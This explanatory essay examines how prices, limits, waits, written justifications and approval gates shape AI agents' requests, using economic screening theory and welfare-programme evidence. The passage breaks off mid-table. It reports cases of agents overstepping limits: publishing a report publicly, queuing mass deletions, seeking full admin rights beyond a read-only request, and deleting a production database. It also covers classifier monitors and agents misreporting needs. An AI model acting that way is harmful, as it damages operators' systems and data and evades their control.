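# Friction on AI agents' resource requests and what it deters

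## What it means to put friction on an AI agent's requests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task in many steps and uses other software to do things like search the web, edit files or run commands. Much of what an agent needs is scarce or restricted. Computing costs money, some data is confidential, and a person who answers an agent's question has to stop doing something else. The companies and individuals who deploy agents, called operators, therefore attach prices, limits, waiting times, forms and approvals to agents' requests. "Friction" means anything like this that makes a request more expensive, slower or more demanding without forbidding it.

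Operators expect friction to reduce the number of requests, but they care about which requests disappear. Friction may mostly deter requests that were not worth granting. Or it may cut useful and useless requests alike, in which case the operator saves on the agent's expenses but loses a similar share of its useful work.

### How an agent asks for something

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a set of tools, each with a schema that describes what the tool does and what inputs it takes. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out the steps. When the model calls a tool, it outputs a structured block, the tool call, containing the tool's name and inputs. Nothing happens until separate code reads the block and runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write. The code then sends back the result, which becomes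 part of the conversation, and the model continues with another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle between user, model and tools as the core logic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

An AI agent's tool call is a piece of text until other code acts on it. The operator can therefore add friction by putting a counter, a form or a person between the request and the action.

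A request is an agent's attempt to obtain something scarce or restricted. The most ordinary example is computation, which providers meter in tokens (fragments of words), and the money those tokens cost. An agent may also request tools such as web search, or access beyond its sandbox, the closed-off part of a computer in which it runs. Codex, for example, starts with network access off and asks for approval to run a command that needs the internet or to edit files outside its working folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In company networks, an agent can apply for lasting access to data. Microsoft lets an agent with its own identity in Entra, its access-management service, request an "access package", a bundle of group memberships, administrative roles and permissions. An agent can also ask a person a question, which uses up that person's attention.

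Some of these requests are worth little. Models call tools they do not need. Anthropic advises developers that summaries, translations and general-knowledge questions do not require a tool.

### The forms friction takes

The most familiar form of friction is a price. Someone who runs Codex through an API key, a credential for metered access, pays OpenAI for the tokens the agent uses. But the bill goes to the operator rather than the agent. The model receives its instructions, the tool schemas and the results of earlier calls. A price that appears in none of these cannot change what the model does in that session, though it may well change what the operator does. A price can affect the agent's own choices only if someone includes it in the text the model reads or in the model's training.

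A budget limit caps how much an agent can request. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, in an internal loop with a maximum number of rounds. If the loop reaches that maximum before the work is finished, it pauses, and the developer's application has to send the conversation back before the model can continue. If the model knows of a limit, each request also leaves less room for later ones, which works much like charging for each request.

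Every tool call causes some delay because it adds at least one round trip between the model and the application. Anthropic warns that on light tasks this overhead can exceed the work itself. Human approval adds longer delays. With Microsoft's access packages, an administrator can require one, two or three stages of approval before the agent gets access.

A justification requirement makes an agent state its reasons before a request goes through. OpenAI's standing instructions for Codex, kept in a public repository linked from its *Codex Prompting Guide*, include such a requirement. In the GPT-5.1 version, when a command has to run outside the sandbox, the model must mark it as needing wider permissions and add a one-sentence explanation. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* describes an approval workflow that checks the business justification before the agent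 receives access. Because that access expires, the agent's sponsor (the person answerable for it) must justify it again or let it lapse.

An approval gate is a point at which a reviewer, human or machine, must approve an agent's action before the agent proceeds. GitLab, a software development platform, has one in beta. As GitLab's *Agent tool governance* explains, when an agent calls a tool in "Always Ask" mode, the work pauses and the user sees a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and Approve and Reject buttons. By default, tools that write or delete require approval, and tools that only read don't. GitLab's "Always Deny" mode is a prohibition rather than friction, because it hides the tool from the agent altogether.

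In practice, these forms of friction overlap. An approval gate also delays the request and often requires the agent to give reasons. If the reviewer is a model, running it also adds to the monetary cost.

### Approval in current products

Approval gates are now a standard part of agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen have runtime approval, which pauses the agent mid-task for a decision. Sixteen let users set boundaries on files, networks or tools, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent's behaviour. The counts may miss undocumented safeguards.

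The products differ in what they show the reviewer, when they interrupt, and which answers they accept. Most show a single command, but Devin, a coding agent, presents a whole plan and later the finished code changes, and Google's Gemini CLI asks the user to widen a particular permission. Some interrupt at every action, while others interrupt only when the agent is about to leave its sandbox or when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. Some accept only a yes or a no, while the software library LangChain also lets the reviewer edit the action before approving it. The most common arrangement adds an "always allow" button, and after one click, later requests of the same kind need no approval. Wang and colleagues observe that permissions in these products mostly widen over a session and seldom shrink.

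Users can also choose how strict the gate is. According to OpenAI, Codex's `untrusted` policy makes the agent ask before any command outside a trusted set, `on-request` makes it ask only at the sandbox boundary, and `never` removes the prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar range of modes, including one that, according to Anthropic's documentation, never prompts and denies whatever would have needed approval. In its plan mode, the agent explores and writes a proposal for the whole task, and in most sessions it cannot edit the code until the user accepts.

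| What happens to a request | Settings with this effect |
|---|---|
| It goes through without review | Claude Code's bypass mode, apart from a few actions; Codex's full access; GitLab's Always Allow |
| A person decides | Claude Code's manual mode; Codex's `on-request` and `untrusted` policies, unless the user picks another reviewer; GitLab's Always Ask |
| A second model decides | Claude Code's auto mode; Codex with auto-review |
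| The software denies it and asks nobody | Claude Code's don't-ask mode; request types that a user turns off in Codex's granular policy |

The third row is the newest, and it makes out of date the survey's claim, by Wang and colleagues, that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Anthropic had introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. In August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and Anthropic has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan. In this mode a separate model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. A user's own rules can still force a prompt, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex's reviewing model reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user.

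### Why operators want friction, and what they pay for it

Cost is the simplest motive for friction, because an agent that searches ten times when two would do runs up a larger bill. Privacy and safety get more attention in the product documents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Anthropic picked these cases to recommend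 its own product, so they illustrate what operators fear but not how often it happens.

Damage can also come from permissions that someone granted too freely at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. Microsoft warns in its guidance that without a formal process, agents' permissions accumulate over time and become a target for attackers who take over an agent's identity.

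But friction takes up reviewers' time. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) came out, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Wang and colleagues estimate that one instruction to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, and Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People who face that many decisions tend to approve without reading. Having a model review the requests saves their attention but uses extra model calls, as OpenAI notes of Codex.

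Friction also causes lost work. An agent that waits for an absent reviewer gets nothing done in the meantime. An agent that gives up on a useful search or a necessary question may finish on time with a worse result, and this loss is harder to notice because the agent never made the request.

### Deterrence, refusal and the hundred requests

Friction can stop a request through refusal, where the agent makes the request and a reviewer or a rule turns it down, or through deterrence, where the friction keeps the agent from making the request. Refusals can be logged, but a request the agent never made leaves no entry. Codex, for example, records each approval and denial of a tool call if the user turns logging on.

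Friction can deter a language model only through what the model learned in training or what it reads during the task. In one version of its Codex instructions, OpenAI told the model to weigh alternatives that need no approval before asking, but in the GPT-5.1 version it told the model not to let the sandbox "deter you from attempting to accomplish the user's task" when a task requires wider permissions. Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so an instruction can reduce requests for a person's attention even with no price or form attached. An agent whose request is rejected in GitLab's system receives a signal and may try another way or stop. Because the signal stays in the conversation, it may also discourage similar requests later.

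Deterrence is selective when the requests it prevents are worth less than those that remain. General suppression removes valuable and worthless requests in about equal proportion. An invented example shows why the difference matters. An agent makes 100 requests, of which 40 are worth 10 units each and 60 are worth 1 unit each. Granting a request uses resources worth 3 units. Without friction, the requests bring in 460 units and use 300, for a net value of 160. Rule A deters 20 of the good requests and 30 of the poor ones. Rule B deters 2 of the good requests and 48 of the poor ones.

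| | Good requests left | Poor requests left | Worth | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 40 | 60 | 460 | 300 | 160 |
| Rule A | 20 | 30 | 230 | 150 | 80 |
| Rule B | 38 | 12 | 392 | 150 | 242 |

Both rules halve the number of requests, but Rule A halves the net value while Rule B raises it by about 50 per cent. A good request adds 7 units of net value and a poor one subtracts 2, so a rule raises the total only if it removes more than 3.5 poor requests for every good one. Rule A removes 1.5 poor requests for every good one, and Rule B removes 24.

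Rule A is pure general suppression because it removes half of each kind of request. It therefore halves the agent's net value, whether positive or negative. An operator whose agent mostly wastes its budget can gain from such crude friction. If only 10 of the 100 requests had been good, the agent would have lost 110 units, and Rule A would have cut the loss to 55.

Even selective friction is not always worth having, because the remaining requests still have to go through it. Suppose Rule B is an approval gate and each of the 50 remaining requests takes reviewer time worth 2 units. The net value falls from 242 to 142, which is less than the agent achieved without a gate. The gate breaks even at 1.64 units of reviewer time per request. The number of requests falls from 100 to 50 under either rule, so these differences in value can't be seen from the request count.

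## The theory of when a cost deters low-value requests

Economists have studied this problem in welfare programmes. A government wants to help the people who would gain most, but it can't see how much each applicant would gain. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that the government can sometimes do better by making the help harder to get. They used the term "ordeal" for a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that directly benefits nobody. Tedious administrative procedures are one of their examples.

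### The screening argument

Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two applicants for the same payment, one who would gain 100 utiles (units of wellbeing) and one who would gain 10. If applying requires an ordeal that costs 11 utiles, the first applicant would end up 89 ahead and the second 1 behind. Only the first applies, so the government pays the applicant who gains more without knowing how much either would gain. Economists call this screening, which means using a cost to make requesters reveal by their choices how much they value something. Any cost between 10 and 100 utiles would separate these two applicants, and a cost just above 10 would waste the least.

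The argument assumes that applicants know what the payment is worth to them, that they bear the cost themselves, and that the cost is no higher for those in greater need. If the ordeal cost the first applicant 101 utiles and the second 9, for example, it would select the wrong person.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that an ordeal sorts people best when it is less of a burden to those who benefit more. Their example is health insurance that pays only for treatment in hospital. Most people in great medical need prefer to be in hospital anyway, so the rule doesn't burden them, but it deters people who need little care. Nichols and Zeckhauser also describe a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home but could get public coverage only in hospital, until President Reagan had the rule waived for her. They accept that any workable restriction will let some impostors through and shut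 out some of the people it was meant to help.

### When the agent misjudges what a request is worth

An agent often has to guess whether a search or a question will help. Suppose half of its possible requests are worth 8 units and half are worth 2, and each request carries a fee of 5. Before deciding whether to make a request, the agent estimates its value, and the estimate is correct with probability q.

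Since the two kinds of request are equally common, an estimate of 8 is right with probability q, and the request's expected value is 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. After an estimate of 2, the expected value is 2q + 8(1 − q), or 8 − 6q. At q = 0.9 the expected values are 7.4 and 2.6. The fee lies between them, so the agent makes a request only when its estimate is 8. The fee therefore deters the 90% of poor requests that the agent estimates correctly and the 10% of good ones that it estimates wrongly. At q = 0.55 the expected values are 5.3 and 4.7. The fee still lies between them, so the agent follows the same rule, but the fee now deters 55% of the poor requests and 45% of the good ones.

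| Chance that the estimate is right (q) | Poor requests deterred | Good requests deterred | Requests left out of 100 | Average worth of those left | Fees that separate the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50 | 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 50 | 7.4 | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 45% | 50 | 5.3 | 4.7 to 5.3 |

The fee halves the number of requests in every row. It deters mainly low-value requests when the agent is well informed, but if the agent is badly informed, it deters requests almost regardless of their value.

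Poor information also makes the fee hard to set. At q = 0.9, fees of 4, 5 and 6 all have the same effect. At q = 0.55, an agent makes every request if the fee is 4 and none if it is 6.

These figures assume that the agent knows how unreliable its estimates are. An agent that treats every estimate as certain would still pay a fee of 6 whenever its estimate was 8. At q = 0.55 those requests are worth 5.3 on average, so it would lose an average of 0.7 on each. Estimates can also be biased. An agent that has misread its instructions has little reason to ask what they mean, so a charge on questions may deter the question that would have saved the task.

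The right fee depends on what the resource costs the operator. Suppose that cost is 3 units and the fee is only an accounting entry, so the operator loses nothing when the agent pays it. Without a fee, 100 requests bring in 500 units and cost 300, for a net value of 200. A fee of 5 raises the net value to 220 at q = 0.9 but lowers it to 115 at q = 0.55, because the fee exceeds the resource's cost and the agent cannot tell which requests to drop. A fee of 3 does at least as well in both cases. At q = 0.9, the agent drops the requests it estimates at 2, and the net value is again 220. At q = 0.55, both expected values exceed 3, so the agent makes every request and the net value stays at 200. An operator who charges what the resource costs therefore doesn't need to know how good the agent's estimates are, as long as the agent knows.

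### What makes a cost count for an agent

A person who queues for three hours loses that time, but an agent doesn't pay for the resources it uses. There are broadly three ways to make a cost influence its requests: an instruction, a training reward, or a limit it can actually reach.

An instruction might tell the model that each search costs 5 units. Nothing is actually deducted, so the effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such statements. The agent may give the stated fee too little weight or too much. In the example, an agent with perfect estimates makes every request if it behaves as if the fee were under 2, and none if it behaves as if the fee were over 8. The agent also has to express the benefit of a search in the same units as the fee. An instruction such as "Search sparingly" provides no exchange rate, and the agent may search less in every situation.

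Training can come closer to making the agent bear the cost. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If they score each attempt as the value of the result minus 5 per request, any request that adds less than 5 lowers the score, so training pushes the model to make only requests that add at least 5. This works only if the score includes the benefit of the request. If the score depends on finishing the task but not on the quality of the answer, a search that only improves the answer lowers the score, and training discourages it along with useless searches. The model may also keep the habits it learned under a penalty of 5 when an operator later charges 1 or 20, unless the penalty varied during training and the model could see it.

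When an agent's requests are limited, how much it gives up by making one depends on which opportunities come later. Suppose it may make three requests and meets five opportunities, worth 2, 8, 2, 8 and 8 units in that order. It gets 12 units if it takes the first three, but 24 if it waits for the three worth 8. Making a request at the first opportunity therefore means giving up 8 units later. With a limit of five or more, the agent can take every opportunity, so it gives up nothing.

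An agent needs more knowledge under a limit than under a fee, because it has to judge opportunities it has not yet met. An agent that ignores the limit until reaching it uses its requests on whichever opportunities come first. If good and poor opportunities arrive in random order, the result is general suppression, in which the agent loses an equal share of both.

### When waiting costs an agent something

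Zeckhauser writes in *Strategic Sorting* that waiting time is the most common ordeal in health care. Waiting deters people because they have other uses for their time. An agent's software can stop a session and resume it later from the stored conversation, so a delay burdens the agent only if it has a deadline or values later results less.

A wait can deter requests by making the result worth less to the agent. Suppose an agent values a result after the wait at 90% of the same result now. It can finish its task immediately without the resource, for a value of W, or wait for the resource, which adds v, and finish with W + v. Waiting is better if 0.9(W + v) is greater than W, so v must exceed W/9. If the task is worth 45 without the resource, the wait has the same effect as a fee of 5, which deters requests worth 2 but not requests worth 8. If the task is worth 9, the wait acts like a fee of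 1 and deters neither kind of request, and if the task is worth 90, it acts like a fee of 10 and deters both.

If the agent can continue the rest of the task while it waits, the delay postpones only the benefit of the request. A request worth 2 is still worth 1.8, so the agent makes it, and the delay does not deter any requests.

A deadline makes delay work more like a limit on the number of requests. If an agent has three hours of work, five hours to do it in, and a one-hour wait for each approval, it can make two requests and still finish on time, but a third makes it miss the deadline. Without a deadline or discounting, delay doesn't separate low-value requests from high-value ones, though the person who wants the result still has to wait.

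### Costs that fall hardest on the best requests

Delay can violate the premise that friction is no more burdensome when the need is greater. If a resource matters most in the most valuable tasks, and waiting also harms those tasks most, the delay may deter the requests that the operator most wants to keep.

Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024), in *Comparison of Screening Devices*, give the general rule that people respond to an ordeal according to the value of the good divided by their own cost of completing the ordeal. Ranking requests by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by value only if differences in cost don't change the order. A request worth 8 that costs 10 to make has a ratio of 0.8, while a request worth 2 that costs 1 has a ratio of 2, so only the less valuable request goes ahead.

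This could easily happen with agents. If the operator deducts fees from an agent's remaining budget, an agent in the middle of a hard task may have the most to gain from another resource and the least budget left to pay the fee. A form that asks for a full account of the task so far takes longest to fill in when the task is complicated.

### What the friction itself uses up

An ordeal can sort people accurately and still not be justified, because it uses up part of what it allocates. Yang and colleagues show this with a population divided equally into poor, middle-class and rich people. A planner has enough money to give a dollar to everyone in two of the three groups, and values a dollar at 3 if it goes to a poor person, 1 if it goes to a middle-class person and 0 if it goes to a rich person. The planner would create an average value of 1.33 per person with perfect information, and 0.89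 by handing the money out at random.

Suppose there are two possible ordeals. At the difficulty needed to keep the rich away, the first costs the poor 98 cents and the middle class 99 cents. It selects the right two groups but leaves them almost nothing, for a total value of about 0.02. The second costs the poor half a cent, the rich 50 cents and the middle class a full dollar. It wrongly selects the rich over the middle class, but the poor keep nearly the whole dollar, and the total value is about 0.995. The second ordeal is therefore much better despite sorting people less accurately, and the first does far worse than a lottery.

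Dworczak (2023), in *Equity-efficiency trade-off in quasi-linear environments*, estimates how much an ordeal wastes in a related model. When people can get extra money by completing a small ordeal, the burden of completing it cancels out half of each extra dollar. The ordeal is still better than an equal payment to everyone if the people who find it easiest value money at more than twice the average. If the planner can already see who is in need, the ordeal only adds waste. For the same reason, an operator who can easily check whether a request is worth granting has little reason to make it burdensome.

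When an agent makes the request, the waste also falls on other people. A welfare applicant loses her own afternoon, but the operator pays for an agent's extra tokens and the user waits for its result. A price that exists only in the agent's instructions or training avoids most of this waste, because it can change the agent's choices without using up tokens or time. Whether models respond to such a price in the right way has to be tested.

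Nichols and Zeckhauser describe another way to limit the waste, by restricting what applicants receive. In their example, a programme pays $5,000 to people who report a low income, some of whom conceal other earnings. The people in real need would spend $2,000 of it on basic housing. If the programme instead gives every recipient $3,000 in cash and basic housing worth $2,000, the people in need are no worse off, but the impostors, who prefer better housing, gain less from cheating. An operator could similarly offer read-only access to a single folder, which is enough for an agent that needs one file from it and of little use for anything else.

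### Four ways a written justification could work

Requiring an agent to justify its requests might deter poor ones because writing takes effort, because writing makes the agent reconsider, because the justification gives a reviewer information, or because the agent expects a reviewer to refuse weak reasons. These mechanisms depend on different assumptions, and an operator who relies on the wrong one may add paperwork with no benefit.

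Effort is the weakest deterrent. If an agent gains 8 units from a good request and 2 from a poor one, the effort of writing a justification deters only the poor request when it outweighs 2 units but not 8. A 60-token justification adds 0.03% to the bill for a session that uses 200,000 tokens. The operator could demand a much longer text, but someone would have to pay for it and perhaps read it.

A written justification that takes little effort could still carry information if good requests were easier to justify than bad ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses this idea to model how education can reveal ability to employers who cannot observe it. The model has two groups of workers, who produce 1 and 2 units. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to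 everyone else. A less productive worker who reaches the threshold nets 2 minus the threshold, so she is better off without education if the threshold is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 minus half the threshold, so she gains by reaching it if it is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education adds nothing to productivity in the model. If both groups faced the same cost, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Spence calls the difference in costs a critical assumption.

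Language models remove much of that difference. A model can defend a worthless search in about as many words as a vital one.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how written applications changed when such models became available. They used about 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application contains a price and a short proposal, much like a cover letter. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

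Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for fit to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal fitted it better to the job, and this held when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same person. For jobs posted after March 2024, the same difference in score was worth about $15. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully.

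Other things changed in those years too, so Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Even so, the total gain to workers and employers together fell by only 1%, partly because nobody spent time on proposals any more.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, most of all those of weaker applicants. The improvements were mainly in standardised passages that mattered less to recruiters, and they did not lead to more interview invitations. Here too, the letters became less informative. An agent's justifications resemble these machine-written applications because a model writes every justification.

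*Selected Communication* (Stratton, 2026) shows, in a model of people sharing information, that even small costs change who speaks. The better-informed may speak more or less as a result, so an operator can't assume that a small cost selects the right requests.

### Reflection, reviewers and expected refusals

Writing down reasons may also improve the agent's estimate of what the request is worth. What a language model has already written influences what it writes next, so reasons written before the decision can change it. In the fee example, a better estimate would raise q, perhaps from 0.55 towards 0.9.

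Better estimates of a request's value do not deter requests by themselves. If an agent gives up nothing by making a request, it will still make one that it correctly estimates to be worth 2. Reflection deters low-value requests only if the agent must give something up to make them or has been instructed not to make requests below a certain value. The point at which the agent writes its explanation also matters. When the explanation is an input to a tool call, the model has already begun the call by the time it writes the explanation, which may then only rationalise the choice. A model that reasons at length before acting could still take the requirement into account earlier.

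Effort and reflection could work even if nobody read the justification. The information channel needs a reader who has some reason to believe what the agent writes. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot check. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* from a graduate course at MIT, notes that such messages carry no information when the sender always wants approval. If some form of words won approval, every sender would use it, and the reviewer would learn nothing from it. An agent that bears no cost is in this position because it benefits from approval whether its request is worth 2 or 8.

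Some communication is still possible when the two sides' aims differ only somewhat. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that the sender then reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages are more informative when preferences are more similar. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, with its numbers treated as hours of computing, an agent needs 0, 4, 8 or 12 hours. The operator wants to grant exactly what the agent needs, but the agent would like 3 hours more. The operator can't trust exact figures, because if it did, an agent that needed nothing would claim 4 hours, which is closer than 0 to the 3 it would like.

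An agent may still be honest in a vaguer report of "low" (0 or 4 hours) or "high" (8 or 12 hours). Suppose a need of 4 hours is four times as common as 0, and 12 is four times as common as 8. The operator grants the average need in each range, which is 3.2 hours for "low" and 11.2 for "high". An agent that needs 4 hours would like 7, and 3.2 is slightly closer to 7 than 11.2 is, so it truthfully reports "low". If all four needs were equally common, the averages would be 2 and 10. The same agent would then falsely report "high", so even the vaguer report would be unreliable.

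An operator can make justifications more informative in several ways. A fee that the agent takes into account brings its aims closer to the operator's. At a fee of 5, the agent no longer wants approval for a request it estimates to be worth 2, so its claim that a request is worthwhile is more informative. Burning money can itself let cheap talk convey more, a result that *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) develops from earlier work. The operator can also ask for evidence that the reviewer can check, such as the error message from a failed command.

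*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the case between checkable evidence and free invention, where lying is possible but costly. Training a model to be honest might create something like this cost. However, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk.

Better information mainly helps the reviewer refuse the right requests. It deters requests only if the agent anticipates the refusals. Suppose a good request is worth 8 units to the agent if approved and a poor one is worth 2, each attempt costs 1 unit, and the reviewer approves 90% of good requests and 20% of poor ones. A good request then has an expected gain of 0.9 × 8 − 1, or 6.2 units, while a poor one has an expected loss of 0.6, so the agent makes only the good request. If the reviewer approved everything,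 the poor request would gain the agent 1 unit, and the agent would make it too. A cost too small to deter any requests on its own can therefore deter poor ones when the agent expects the reviewer to refuse most of them.

This can fail in three ways. If the agent loses nothing by asking or by being refused, a request is worth making even with a 20% chance of approval. If the reviewer approves a random 10% of requests, the agent loses 0.2 units on average by making a good request, so the reviewer deters good and poor requests alike. Deterrence also fails if the agent doesn't know how the reviewer behaves, which it can learn only from its training, its instructions or earlier refusals in the same conversation.

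### Why a charge per request favours bigger requests

A fixed charge on each request gives an agent a reason to make fewer, larger requests. Suppose the agent wants to read four files, each worth 2 units to it, and the charge is 5 units per request. It would not request any one file alone, but it would request all four together, because they are worth 8. Once the agent has decided to make a request, adding another file does not raise the charge. The charge therefore has no influence on what the request contains, and the agent can include low-value files with a valuable one.

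The same applies to amounts. An agent that uses D units of computing a day at a steady rate and requests them in batches of s units makes D/s requests a day. If each request costs F, the requests cost FD/s a day. The agent holds half a batch unused on average, which costs hs/2 a day if holding one unit for a day costs h. The combined daily cost is lowest when s equals the square root of 2FD/h. With D = 100, F = 5 and h = 0.1, the best batch is 100 units, or one request a day. If the operator raises F to 20, the best batch is 200 units, which halves the number of requests to one every two days, but the agent still uses 100 units a day. If holding unused units costs the agent nothing, it should request as much as it can get at the start.

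Agents can bundle permission requests by asking for broader access. One request for a whole folder involves less friction for the agent than three requests for three files, but it also exposes every other file in the folder, and the operator bears that risk. People who answer prompts have a similar incentive to grant broad access, since each prompt takes a fixed amount of effort and clicking "always allow" spares them later ones. That may be one reason permissions mostly widen over a session, as Wang and colleagues observed.

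An operator can weaken the incentive to bundle by charging for the size or breadth of a request rather than a flat amount per request. If every file costs 1.25 units, whether requested alone or with others, the agent gains nothing by bundling and has a reason to leave out files worth less than that. Some grouping is still useful because a reviewer needs time to understand a task, and one plan with ten actions may take less time to review than ten separate prompts. The reviewer then has to check each part of the plan, since the agent's decision to ask shows only that the plan as a whole was worth the charge.

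## Field evidence from people who face forms, waits and approvals

Indonesia's cash-transfer programme PKH pays very poor families an average of about $130 a year for up to six years. Officials can't easily observe what a village household consumes, so they score it on about 30 visible facts, such as its roofing material and whether it owns a motorbike. In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues used the programme's 2011 expansion to test whether making people apply would select poorer households.

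Researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials followed the usual procedure. They took a list of households from an earlier survey, added others that village leaders or interviewers thought were poor, visited them all and enrolled those that passed the eligibility test. In the other group, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and answer the questions there. The trip and the wait cost the average household about $1.70 in time and money.

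Richer households were less likely to apply. At the 5th percentile of consumption, 61% of households applied, compared with 39% at the middle of the range and 10% at the 95th percentile. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the benefit in the application villages and 7% in the others. In the richer half, where nobody should have received it, 1% did in the application villages and 2.5% in the others. Officials interviewed about the same share of households under both procedures (38% and 35%), so the improvement came from which households they interviewed.

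The usual procedure was a weak benchmark because its list missed many poor families. Alatas and colleagues also simulated testing every household. This would have let in more people who were not poor, but it would probably have missed fewer of the very poor than the application process did. About 40% of the poorest households never applied, although the payments were worth far more to them than the trip cost.

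### Why a longer journey added so little

Within the application villages, Alatas and colleagues also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. The near sites averaged 0.27 km away and the far ones 1.83 km.

| Households | Applied at near sites | Applied at far sites | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty line | 59.3% | 53.2% | 10% |
| Above the poverty line | 39.0% | 34.1% | 13% |

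The longer trip deterred poor and richer households about equally, which is general suppression. But the estimate is imprecise, and the data also fit a modest improvement or worsening in selection.

So the same kind of hurdle selected applicants well when the government introduced it and hardly at all when the researchers increased it. Alatas and colleagues attribute this to what households expected to happen after they applied. Before registration, facilitators held meetings in each neighbourhood, told people that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. A household with median consumption had only a 3.6% chance of passing. At those odds, six years of payments are worth about $28, before discounting for the wait. That is still more than $1.70, but in the researchers' model the average household also has a reluctance to apply equivalent to about $8, which may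 reflect the bother of applying at all.

They then used the model to simulate a village where everyone expects the same chance of success. At far sites, 47% of households below the poverty line would apply and 46% of those above it, so nearly all the selection would disappear. The trip deterred richer households more than poorer ones because richer households expected to fail the test that followed it.

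An invented example shows why a further increase in friction does less good. Suppose there are 100 possible requests. Sixty are poor, with an expected gain of 0.4 units each, because a reviewer would probably refuse them. The other 40 are good: 20 have an expected gain of 3 units each and 20 have an expected gain of 7. Friction that takes 0.5 units from each request's gain deters all 60 poor requests. Raising it to 2 deters no others, but takes an extra 1.5 units from each of the remaining 40. Raising it to 4 deters the 20 good requests with an expected gain of 3.

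Real requesters also differ in how busy, confident or well informed they are, which blurs these thresholds, so each increase tends to remove a few requests of every kind. Alatas and colleagues show that a small increase improves selection if and only if it drives away a larger share of rich applicants than of poor ones. For each group, that share is f/(1 − F) multiplied by the extra burden on the group, where 1 − F is the proportion of the group that still applies and f measures how many of its members are on the verge of not applying. Even if the trip is a greater burden for the rich, the increase may not improve selection, because there may be few rich applicants left near the threshold.

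In the model, making the wait six times as long would also have had almost no effect on how much the programme reduced poverty. It would have raised applicants' costs by about 171% and lowered the application rate from 37.9% to 35.4%.

### Costs that deter the people a programme is for

Adding a hurdle does not always screen out the right people. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) studied a health-insurance programme that stopped enrolling people automatically and required them to take one extra step. Enrolment fell by 33%, and the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and economically disadvantaged.

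Healthy people have less need of insurance, but they also cost the insurer less. Invented figures can show the problem that Shepard and Wagner identify. Suppose a healthy person values cover at $1,500 and costs the insurer $1,000, while a sick person values it at $5,000 and costs $5,500. A burden equivalent to $2,000 deters only the healthy person, whose cover is worth $500 more than it costs, and keeps the sick person, whose cover is worth $500 less than it costs. Friction that screens requests by their value alone can therefore deter the wrong ones when less valuable requests also take fewer resources to meet.

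Closing local offices in the United States had a clearer bad effect. The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Its field offices help applicants with the paperwork, and a separate state agency makes the medical decision. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) examined 118 closings by comparing areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

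After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16%. Deshpande and Li define targeting as better if making it harder to apply raises the chance that an applicant qualifies. Here that chance fell by about 7% (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). Each postal area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful applicants per quarter, so about 79% of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with 55% of applications in the comparison areas.

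Deshpande and Li sorted applicants by what the agency eventually decided, which gives a rough scale of severity.

| Decision on the application | Fall in applications after a closing |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% |
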